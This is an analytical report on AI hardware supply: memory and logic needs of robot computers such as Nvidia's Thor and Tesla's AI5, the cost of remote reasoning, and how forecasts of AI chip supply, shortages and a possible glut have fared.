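Memory bandwidth matters more for many robot models. The three larger Thor modules all read memory at 273 GB per second, about a thirtieth of the rate of a Blackwell data-centre chip. A model that makes ten decisions a second can therefore read at most 27 GB per decision, which fits into the T3000's 32 GB. This supports the plausibility of Nvidia's claim that the T3000, with a quarter of the T5000's memory, runs language and robot models about as well.

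More memory still helps a robot that keeps several models loaded. It also helps with a mixture-of-experts model, which has to store all its parameters but reads only a fraction of them for each token.

Nvidia's robot model Cosmos 3 Edge has only 4 billion parameters, and Nvidia says developers can adapt it to a particular robot in about a day. At four bits per parameter it takes up 2 GB, so a Thor module could read it up to 136 times a second. A 70-billion-parameter model would take up 35 GB, which Thor could read only about eight times a second. At one read per token, the robot would wait about 13 seconds for the larger model to write a 100-token plan.

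A Blackwell chip in a data centre could in theory write the same plan in under half a second. Even over a slow mobile connection, the plan would reach the robot long before the onboard computer had finished its own. For large models, a data centre is both faster and more capable, as long as a pause is acceptable if the connection fails.

### What the memory shortage costs robot makers

In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of the T5000 from $2,999 to $4,999 and that of the T4000 from $1,999 to $2,999. It gave no reason, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, though industry observers blamed memory. The two increases support that explanation, because the T5000 has twice as much memory as the T4000 and both prices rose by about $16 per gigabyte. The cheapest modules don't follow this pattern, as the 4 GB Orin Nano rose by $150 and the 8 GB version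 by only $100.

In April, CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reported that Nvidia was discontinuing four families of Jetson modules from 2021 or earlier sooner than planned, because the older type of memory they use had become scarce and expensive. A company with a robot designed around one of these modules has to redesign the robot or stock up on modules.

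Robot makers have responded by using less memory. Nvidia says UBTech and Agile Robots cut their use by up to 15 GB and could then move from the 64 GB version of Orin to the 32 GB one. At the July prices, that move saves $1,200 per robot. *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a post on a forum for robot developers, asks about boards with AMD, Intel or Qualcomm chips instead, and expresses concern for students and hobbyists as well as larger fleets. The alternative boards also need DRAM, so switching is unlikely to avoid the whole increase.

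If a humanoid costs $30,000 to build, an extra $2,000 for the computer adds about 7 per cent, which would rarely decide whether the robot is worth building. Getting the memory may be a bigger problem than the added cost, because robot makers compete for LPDDR with server makers, whose orders earn memory makers more. One Nvidia Vera processor has as much LPDDR as 16 robots with an AI5 each. According to *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026), robot companies have therefore started asking memory makers for the kind of long-term contracts that cloud companies have.

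### Tesla's AI5 and its memory

By April 2026, Tesla had chosen robots over cars for its AI5 chip. Musk said on an earnings call that month that the chip would go into Optimus and data centres (Electrek, 2026). In November, he said the chip's other early use would be in Tesla's training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power*.

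Musk's decision to keep cars on AI4 makes a small supply of AI5 chips go further, though he did not give a chip shortage as the reason. Tesla builds about 1.6 million cars a year, and putting two AI5s in each would take as many chips as 3.2 million robots. The decision may not be final. After Tesla reportedly cancelled its interim car chip, 出行白皮书 (2026) said in *特斯拉砍掉AI4.5项目，对内存芯片厂商是利好还是利空？* that the company was considering AI5 and its successor AI6 for cars. That seems to conflict with Musk's statement ten days earlier that cars would stay on AI4.

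Memory was the part that Musk said he could not get enough of. His announcements came within about a day of each other:

| Date | AI5 memory per chip | Reason Musk gave |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 144 GB | – |
| 1 October 2026 | 72 GB | To secure enough memory for Optimus and cut costs |
| 2 October 2026 | 96 GB | Tesla would have been the only buyer of the lowest-density LPDDR5 |

cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) gives the dates and the second reason. An unusual memory part is risky in a shortage because its maker has no other customer for it and little reason to keep producing it. Musk also cut AI6's memory from 216 GB to 144 GB.

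Tesla's cut to the memory in each robot means the same amount of memory now equips 50 per cent more robots than under the original plan. Musk had said in July that Micron was selling Tesla memory on reasonable terms, according to TechNews' *SpaceXAI 同步受惠？* (2026), but Tesla evidently still could not get all the memory it wanted.

Musk expects halving the AI5 chip's memory to have a negligible effect on Optimus because bandwidth, which he has left unchanged, will usually be the limit, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). The Thor modules suggest he is right about a single model that has to react quickly. But Tesla presumably had a reason for planning 144 GB, and nobody can test his claim until robots are working with the chip.

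Tesla also saved silicon by leaving the conventional graphics processor and the image signal processor out of its AI5 chip. Musk said this made it possible to keep the die to half the maximum size, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says Tesla's next-gen AI5 chip is 40x faster than AI4*.

Musk's claims about cost are harder to believe. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported that in August he said AI5 could cost around a tenth as much as Nvidia's products. A tenth of the T5000's price is $500. For a complete computer to cost that little, its 96 GB of memory would have to cost less than about $5 per gigabyte, and Nvidia raised its Thor prices by three times that. Musk may have been leaving out the memory or comparing AI5 with a data-centre chip.

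Volume production of the AI5 is due to begin in April 2027, at TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas. That is 12 months after TSMC's version taped out, which is at the short end of the usual range between tape-out and volume production. TSMC's first Arizona fab does not make 3 nm chips and its second will not be ready by April, so the first AI5s will probably come from Taiwan or arrive later. Samsung reportedly began trial production in Texas in September 2026.

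### Chips for a million robots and for 100 million

New chips often have poor yields at first, so suppose that only 70 per cent of the 132 AI5-sized dies on a wafer work, which leaves 92. If each robot has one chip, a million robots need

1,000,000 ÷ 92 ≈ 11,000 wafers,

or about 0.3 per cent of the advanced logic wafers available for chips produced in 2025. A hundred million robots would need 1.1 million wafers, about a third of that supply.

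The memory needed depends on the design. World demand for DRAM in 2026 is about 49 billion GB, so the shares are:

| Memory per robot | Example | One million robots | 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | Thor T3000 | 0.07% | 7% |
| 72 GB | AI5, as announced on 1 October | 0.15% | 15% |
| 96 GB | AI5, current plan | 0.2% | 20% |
| 144 GB | AI5, original plan | 0.3% | 29% |
| 200 GB | Micron's forecast | 0.4% | 41% |

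Micron's finance chief told investors that a humanoid would need more than 200 GB of DRAM, which cnBeta describes as a forecast for the end of the decade. Micron sells DRAM and would benefit from such demand. UBTech's savings and Tesla's cuts suggest that humanoids will use less memory than this, at least while memory is expensive.

Existing factories could supply chips for a million robots a year with little effect on other chip buyers. For a hundred million a year, either new fabs would be needed for both logic and memory, or wafers would have to be diverted from phones, cars and data centres. Musk's planned Terafab is partly an attempt to prepare for demand on that scale.

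### When the data centre needs more chips than the robots

These figures exclude the data-centre chips that do a robot's slower reasoning. If each robot constantly uses a large language model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro give the number of Nvidia GB300s that a million robots need at 50 per cent utilisation. A wafer yields the logic dies for about 21 of these chips, and the HBM on each chip takes as much wafer area as 860 GB of ordinary DRAM.

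| For a million robots | GB300 chips | Logic wafers | Memory (million GB of ordinary DRAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard computers only | – | 11,000 | 96 |
| Added by constant reasoning at 20 tokens/s | 38,000 | 1,800 | 33 |
| Added at 36 tokens/s | 318,000 | 15,000 | 270 |
| Added at 50 tokens/s | 956,000 | 46,000 | 820 |
| Added at 50 tokens/s, a tenth of the time | 96,000 | 4,600 | 82 |

The data centre needs more memory than the robots themselves if fewer than nine robots share a GB300, and it also needs more logic wafers if fewer than about four share one. At 50 tokens per second, each robot needs almost a whole GB300, so 100 million robots would need 96 million GB300s, about 16 times the number of chips Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026. At 20 tokens per second, they would need 3.8 million, about two-thirds of that year's expected production.

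The bottom row assumes that the robots use the chips at different times. If most of them work during the day in the same region, many will send prompts at once and the operator will need more chips. Robots would also send camera images, which add tokens to every prompt. But a household robot that has cleared the same table a hundred times may rarely need a new plan.

The cost of remote reasoning gives developers a strong reason to keep it short or slow. In late November 2026, renting a B300, the GPU in a GB300, cost $10.85 an hour. At that price, constant reasoning costs about 40 cents per robot-hour at 20 tokens per second and more than $10 at 50 tokens per second. A T5000 used eight hours a day for three years costs 57 cents an hour, not counting electricity. At the faster speed, remote reasoning would cost more per hour than the wages of many workers a robot might replace.

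### Other limits and forecasts of growth

Mechanical parts may hold robots back sooner than chips. A humanoid needs dozens of actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move its joints. If it has 40 and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a month, only 67 per cent of robots (0.99⁴⁰) get through the month without an actuator failure. Hands are especially difficult because many moving parts have to fit into a small space and survive repeated knocks.

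The computer makes some of these problems worse. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery that used 500 watts, including 130 for a T5000, could work for four hours. With a T3000, which uses about half as much power as a T5000, it could work for 4.6 hours. With an AI5 that drew 400 watts, half of EVwire's estimate for a complete car computer under heavy load, it could work for only 2.6 hours. In that case Tesla would need a larger battery or a more efficient chip before it needed more wafers.

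Software is probably the most important limit for now. If a robot needs six minutes of human help every hour, one person can look after at most ten robots, so the owner saves much less on wages than if the robots worked unaided. Better models could fix this, but a shortage of accelerators would slow their development, as it would for robotaxis.

The number of robots is still very small. 박 reports that Counterpoint expects the computers in humanoids to need 8,300 terabits of DRAM in 2026, or about a million gigabytes. That is enough for 16,000 robots with 64 GB each, or 32,000 with 32 GB each. TSMC could make 16,000 AI5-sized chips, one per robot, from fewer than 200 wafers. A general shortage of logic or memory would not stop companies building robots in such numbers.

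Counterpoint expects demand to reach 172,000 terabits, or 21.5 million GB, in 2030. That is 21 times as much, but only 0.04 per cent of this year's DRAM demand. It would equip about 220,000 robots with 96 GB each, or 110,000 with the 200 GB that Micron expects. The forecast doesn't cover whether memory makers will supply that much, but they easily could at this scale.

If annual robot production kept growing about 2.1-fold a year, the rate Counterpoint expects for the memory used in robots, it would rise from 220,000 in 2030 to 100 million in about 2038. Chipmakers would then have more than a decade to build the extra fabs, several times as long as one fab takes. A faster rise could cause a chip shortage. If robots suddenly became good enough to sell in the tens of millions around 2030, carmakers and others might convert their plants to build them, but chipmakers would need to have started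 new fabs two to four years earlier.

Musk's expectations go far beyond either case. He has said that robots will eventually outnumber people, and he made his October announcement in reply to an X user who had calculated how much DRAM that would require. Ten billion robots with 200 GB each would need 2 trillion GB, or 44 years of world production at the user's figure of 45 billion GB a year. If each robot had 96 GB and production were spread over 20 years, they would need 48 billion GB a year, about as much as all the world's phones, computers, cars and data centres now use.

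## Forecasts of chip supply and how they have fared

Musk talks about billions of robots decades from now, but most forecasts of AI chip supply stop at 2030 or earlier. Forecasters extrapolate from past growth, add up factory capacity, rely on suppliers' stated plans, or collect the judgments of people who follow the industry.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that the stock of AI computing power will keep growing at its recent rate. After n years,

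future stock = present stock × (growth factor per year)ⁿ.

Figures for the present stock of AI chips are based on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for most of these sales estimates span a factor of about two, and it is least sure of Amazon's chips. It estimates that the world total was around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, probably from an earlier version of Epoch AI's data.

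A starting figure that is 20 per cent too high makes the forecast 20 per cent too high. An error in the growth rate distorts the forecast more because it compounds. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. A summary of that work, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a range of 2.7 to 4.1. Starting from 20 million, three years of growth at those rates gives between 390 million and 1.4 billion at the end of 2028, with 720 million at the central rate.

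By October, Epoch AI had found that sales of new computing power had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach 313 million at the end of 2028, less than half the forecast that includes the boom year of 2023 in the trend. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

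Extrapolating a trend also doesn't account for factory capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected the world's capacity to serve a given AI model through 2032, using a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, or about 1,500-fold over six years. ASML's plans would roughly double the number of EUV machines in three years, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from better chips.

### Adding up factory capacity

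The alternative is to start with the parts of a chip. The forecaster estimates how fast the output of the scarcest part can grow, and multiplies that by the improvement in chip design:

growth in computing power = growth in the scarcest part × improvement per unit of silicon.

AI 2027 used this method in April 2025. It expected packaging and HBM to limit production, with the output of each doubling every year. It divided that doubling by 1.2 because the newer versions are harder to make, so production would grow about 1.65-fold a year. It also expected chips of a given area to do 1.35 times as much work each year, so computing power would grow by 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2-fold a year.

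This method works best for forecasts one to three years ahead, because any fab that will produce wafers in that time is already under construction. Its largest errors come from misidentifying the scarcest part or misjudging how much capacity AI companies can take from makers of phones and other products.

The two methods can give very different totals for 2028. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 12 million of them delivered that year, the trend would imply deliveries of 30 million in 2026, 75 million in 2027 and 188 million in 2028.

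But in SemiAnalysis' model, AI chips and the processors that go with them already take 86 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, so they could take few more from phones after that. If wafer output then grows by 25 per cent a year and chips still improve 1.35-fold a year, deliveries would grow 1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 1.69-fold a year. AI 2027 assumed that chip production would grow by 25 per cent a year after 2027, and ASML's plans would add EUV machines at about the same rate.

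| Million H100-equivalents | Delivered 2026 | Delivered 2027 | Delivered 2028 | Stock, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 30 | 75 | 188 | 313 |
| Wafers limit growth from 2028 | 30 | 75 | 127 | 252 |
| Wafers limit growth from 2027 | 30 | 51 | 85 | 186 |

The capacity limit lowers the total by a fifth if it takes effect in 2028 and by two-fifths if in 2027. All three rows start with the same figure for 2026, which looks about right. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make chips equal to 23 million H100s in 2026, and the other designers will add several million more.

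### What suppliers and forecasting platforms say

Chipmakers' guidance to investors has mostly been too low in this boom, even though they know their own orders and building plans. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) reported that SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow by 60 per cent a year. The HBM market grew by 94 per cent in 2025, according to Micron's figures.

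TSMC planned to expand its advanced packaging capacity by 60 per cent a year through 2026. It expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity by about 69 per cent in 2025, and will expand it by another 80 to 110 per cent in 2026 if TrendForce's forecast for the end of that year is right. Suppliers have good reason to set targets too low, because investors punish them for missing targets.

Prediction platforms have added little so far. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) showed an estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents, from only three forecasters. If the stock reaches 50 million at the end of 2026, that estimate implies that only about 15 million will be added in 2027, half as many as in 2026. Sales would have to fall sharply for that to happen, unless the question counts fewer chips than Epoch AI does.

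### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI studied whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run, measured in arithmetic operations, that each of four possible limits would allow. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, across many American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
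| AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It forecast that electricity would become the limit first, followed by chip production.

For chips, it projected that GPU die production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, in line with packaging and HBM. It assumed that about a fifth of advanced logic wafers would go to AI, that the best-equipped developer would get 10 to 40 per cent of the chips, and that this developer would use 80 per cent of its share for training. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

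That is a forecast for one developer, so the world total would be much larger. If the developer has 40 per cent of the world's chips, then

world total = 100 million ÷ (0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 310 million,

and at 10 per cent it is 1.25 billion. To get there from 20 million in the five years to the end of 2030, the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.7 or 2.3 a year. Sales have been growing 2.5-fold, so supply is ahead of the study's median in both cases, though only slightly in the second.

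The projection for dies has also held up. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per unit of silicon grows 1.35-fold, the amount of silicon grows by about 85 per cent a year, near the top of the study's range.

The study was less accurate on wafers. It mentioned that Nvidia might outbid Apple for most of TSMC's best capacity, but left this out of its main projection. AI chips used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, below the fifth that the study assumed, but their share of 3 nm wafers rose to nearly 60 per cent in 2026.

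It also seems to have underestimated how fast companies could build data centres. Its central estimate was that American data-centre capacity would grow by 50 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. In *Datacenters 2027*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the world to add about that much in 2027 alone. They count more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 well-advanced sites due for delivery that year. Epoch AI had described its estimates as conservative, which proved true for electricity.

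### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027's forecast is easier to check because it gives a figure for every year. The right-hand column uses Epoch AI's later estimates and extends the 2.5-fold trend to the ends of 2026 and 2027.

| Year | Forecast production (million H100-equivalents) | Forecast stock at year's end | Later estimate of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | About 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | About 20 |
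| 2026 | 25 | 40 | About 50 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | About 125 |

AI 2027's forecast for 2025 was within about 10 per cent of the later estimate, partly because two errors offset each other. It overestimated the starting stock of AI chips and underestimated how fast the stock would grow. It forecast 2.1-fold growth in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled.

Much of the error in AI 2027's starting figure came from overestimating Google's chip production. AI 2027 assumed that all companies together produced 2 million H100-equivalents in 2023, with Nvidia making 1.2 million and Google most of the rest. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for that year add up to about 1.1 million for Nvidia and 0.2 million for Google's TPUs. The estimates don't cover Amazon, AMD or Huawei in 2023, but those companies made too few chips to account for the difference.

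Production rose faster than AI 2027 predicted, and the gap is now wider than in 2025. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is nearly as large as the 25 million that AI 2027 forecast for the whole industry.

AI 2027 also judged that logic wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028. It reasoned that AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023, and would need no more than about 40 per cent by 2027 even if their production doubled every year. This estimate may still prove correct for the two nodes together. But TSMC's C.C. Wei was already calling wafers the bottleneck in January 2026, because so many customers wanted 3 nm at once. TSMC's 5 nm capacity is of little use to a company whose chip is designed for 3 nm until TSMC converts the production line.

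### When the shortage will end

Suppliers have given several dates for the end of the shortage, and the dates have moved back.

| Date | Speaker | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Wei, TSMC | Supply can meet demand, but not until 2027 |
| By May 2026 | Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix | Memory shortage could last until 2030 |
| By May 2026 | Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | Memory well short of demand "for the foreseeable future" |
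| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Memory stays short through 2027 |
| June 2026 | Wei, TSMC | TSMC will be unable to meet demand for years |
| October 2026 | ASML | EUV machines short in both 2027 and 2028 |

CNAS reported the first three statements. Wei's tone changed in less than two months. Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* reported from TSMC's shareholder meeting in early June that Wei expected the shortage to last for years and to include wafers as well as packaging. In the same week, TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* reported that the shortage would last until 2027 and perhaps longer. The April statement may have been less optimistic than it sounds, since "not until 2027" can also mean that 2027 is the earliest date.

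Wei's own estimates of construction times imply a later date. He said a new plant takes two to three years to build and another year or two to expand production, so a plant begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Some capacity will come earlier, from TSMC's second Arizona plant, a new plant in Tainan in the first half of 2027, and another in Kumamoto, Japan, by 2028. TSMC is also adding 3 nm capacity after the node reached its planned size, which it had never done with an older node.

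SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage until 2030 roughly fits those construction times, but the company benefits if customers believe it, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts at high prices.

End dates are hard to predict because they depend on the difference between two fast growth rates. If demand is larger than supply but grows more slowly,

years until supply catches up = ln(demand ÷ supply) ÷ ln(supply growth ÷ demand growth).

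Suppose factories can meet 80 per cent of demand today and supply grows 2.5-fold a year. If demand grows 2.2-fold a year, supply catches up in 1.7 years. If demand grows 2.4-fold, it takes 5.5 years, and if demand grows 2.5-fold or faster, supply never catches up. Nobody can measure the growth in demand precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a supplier could move its forecast of when supply will catch up from 2027 to 2030 without having learned much.

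### Which input would run short

Forecasters have also had to keep changing their view of what would limit AI.

| Forecast | Expected limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Electricity first, then packaging and HBM | Electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, but chips were tighter in early 2026 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Packaging and HBM through 2027 | HBM ran short in 2025, and 3 nm wafers by early 2026 |
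| CNAS, May 2026 | Logic and memory, with packaging easing | In July TSMC said packaging was limiting its customers |
| Ontiveros and colleagues, October 2026 | Could move from data centres to chips | Too early to tell |

These forecasts were mostly right about the following year but less reliable after that, partly because companies spend most on whatever limits their output, as TSMC did with packaging in 2025. A forecast that correctly identifies the scarcest input may therefore encourage spending that eases the shortage and makes the forecast out of date.

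The October forecast implies that data centres could run short of chips, the reverse of the usual worry about electricity. SemiAnalysis had expected 43 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner thought 25 was more likely, but called this a "hunch". If all the space were for AI and each megawatt supported 480 GB300-type chips, 43 gigawatts would take about 21 million chips and 25 gigawatts would take 12 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Chips from Google and other designers will fill some of the space, and fewer of Nvidia's Rubin chips will be needed per megawatt because each uses more power, but 43 gigawatts would probably still be hard to fill.

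### Whether forecasters misjudged demand or supply

Most of the large forecasting errors since 2023 have been about demand, and most of those forecasts were too low. The clearest examples are chipmakers' low investment in 2023 and 2024 and ASML's cautious forecast for 2026.

Forecasts of supply were closer. AI 2027's forecast of the stock of AI chips was about 10 per cent too low for 2025 and looks about 20 per cent too low for 2026. Both errors are within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's estimates.

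The two kinds of error are connected, because high demand led chipmakers to produce more than anyone had planned. They had little time to build new fabs, so most of the extra chips came from existing lines, as AI companies took over wafers and memory that phone makers would otherwise have used. Forecasters could estimate the capacity of those lines fairly well but had much less information about how many chips AI companies would want.

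A few estimates of demand have been too high, probably including Epoch AI's figure of tenfold growth a year.

### Forecasts of concentration

Few forecasters have published 2030 market shares for Nvidia, custom chips, TSMC or Taiwan. AI 2027 contains the most detailed forecast of concentration, which covers ownership of AI chips at the end of 2027. It gives Microsoft, Google and Amazon 18 per cent each, Meta and xAI 9 per cent each, China's four largest internet companies 8 per cent together, and a leading AI developer 6 per cent.

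Those shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 1,200, the same as at the end of 2025. The forecast for Google already looks doubtful, because AI 2027 expected its share to fall from 21 to 18 per cent and it had about 25 per cent at the end of 2025. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 per cent by then, according to Epoch AI, while the four largest owners in AI 2027's forecast would have only 63 per cent in 2027.

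AI 2027 predicted that the use of computing power would become more concentrated than its ownership, with the two or three largest developers each using 15 to 20 per cent of the world's total by the end of 2027. OpenAI used about 9 per cent of the chips delivered by the end of 2025. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading developer would use about 10 gigawatts of electricity by December 2027. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's internal forecast for that year as in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

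One forecast estimates each world region's share of computing power until 2031, but it takes its global totals largely from AI 2027, so it is not independent evidence. AI 2027 expected China to keep about 12 per cent of the world's computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States.

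An extrapolation is the best available substitute for a forecast for chip designers. If shipments of custom-chip servers and GPU servers kept growing at the rates expected for 2026, the custom-chip share would rise from 27.8 per cent that year to 48 per cent in 2030.

Recent figures for computing power don't show such a shift. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5 per cent of the total, and Google 976,000, or 22 per cent, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter to reach 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Somala and You (2026) in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If the whole market grew at the 2.5-fold yearly rate over those three quarters, it reached about 9 million, so Google's share was still 22 per cent and would have fallen without that doubling.

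For Taiwan, TSMC has said that up to 30 per cent of its production at 2 nm and newer nodes will take place abroad. If TSMC keeps 90 per cent of the world's advanced logic and meets that goal,

Taiwan's share = 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent.

Rißka thinks the goal could be difficult to reach. If only 20 per cent moves abroad, Taiwan keeps 72 per cent.

TSMC's share could fall if Samsung catches up, which Korean media have suggested might happen within ten years. Wei replied "Dream on" and pointed out that people had predicted the same thing ten and twenty years earlier. Rißka adds that Samsung could not replace TSMC quickly even with an equally good process, because most of its factories make memory.

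### The case for a glut

Chipmakers could end up with too much capacity even if people use more AI every year. Their sales add to the stock of chips, and those sales can fall while the stock is still growing.

If the trend continues through 2027, the world will have 125 million H100-equivalents, 75 million of them delivered that year. If customers then want 50 per cent more computing power in 2028, they would need another 62.5 million, 17 per cent fewer than they bought in 2027. Factories able to make 127 million, as in the earlier example, would be half idle. Customers would have to double the world's stock in one year to buy their full output.

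The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, but each doubling costs more than the last. AI 2027 put the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent at $15,000 in 2027. If that cost fell by another quarter in 2028, 127 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.4 trillion, twice what the five largest hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026.

AI developers would have to earn much of that money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic would be spending nearly $160 billion a quarter two years later. If its revenue did not keep up, investors would have to cover the difference, and they could stop at any time.

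*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that the computing power used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Much of the capacity chipmakers are now building will open in the same years, so a slowdown then would leave more factories idle than a slowdown today. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for CSIS, Howell (2026) also identifies a risk of overcapacity in memory.

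Some critics suspect that there is already a glut. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, questions where the chips that companies have bought are. A gap between chips sold and chips running is normal in a fast-growing market, however. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and each chip takes three months to install, then

share of chips not yet running = 1 − 2.5^(−0.25) ≈ 20 per cent.

With a six-month delay the share is 37 per cent. Unused chips therefore indicate a glut only if they sit idle for longer than installation takes, or if their owners can't find users once the chips are running. Late data centres could also leave chips in warehouses while customers are still short of computing power. If chipmakers supplied enough chips for 43 gigawatts in 2027 and Gerstner's figure of 25 gigawatts was right, more than 8 million GB300-type chips would have no data centre to run in.

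A glut in 2027 is less likely because Nvidia and others have already committed to buy the parts under long contracts. From 2028 on, a glut becomes more likely if spending by AI companies levels off, if efficiency improves faster than use grows, or if customers have ordered too much and TSMC and the memory makers open their new factories on time.

A glut would hurt some suppliers more than others. AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*), so if their sales halved, TSMC would lose about a sixth. It could offer some of the freed 3 nm wafers to phone makers, but it would have few other customers for its CoWoS packaging lines. Memory makers could move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM for phones, cars and robots.
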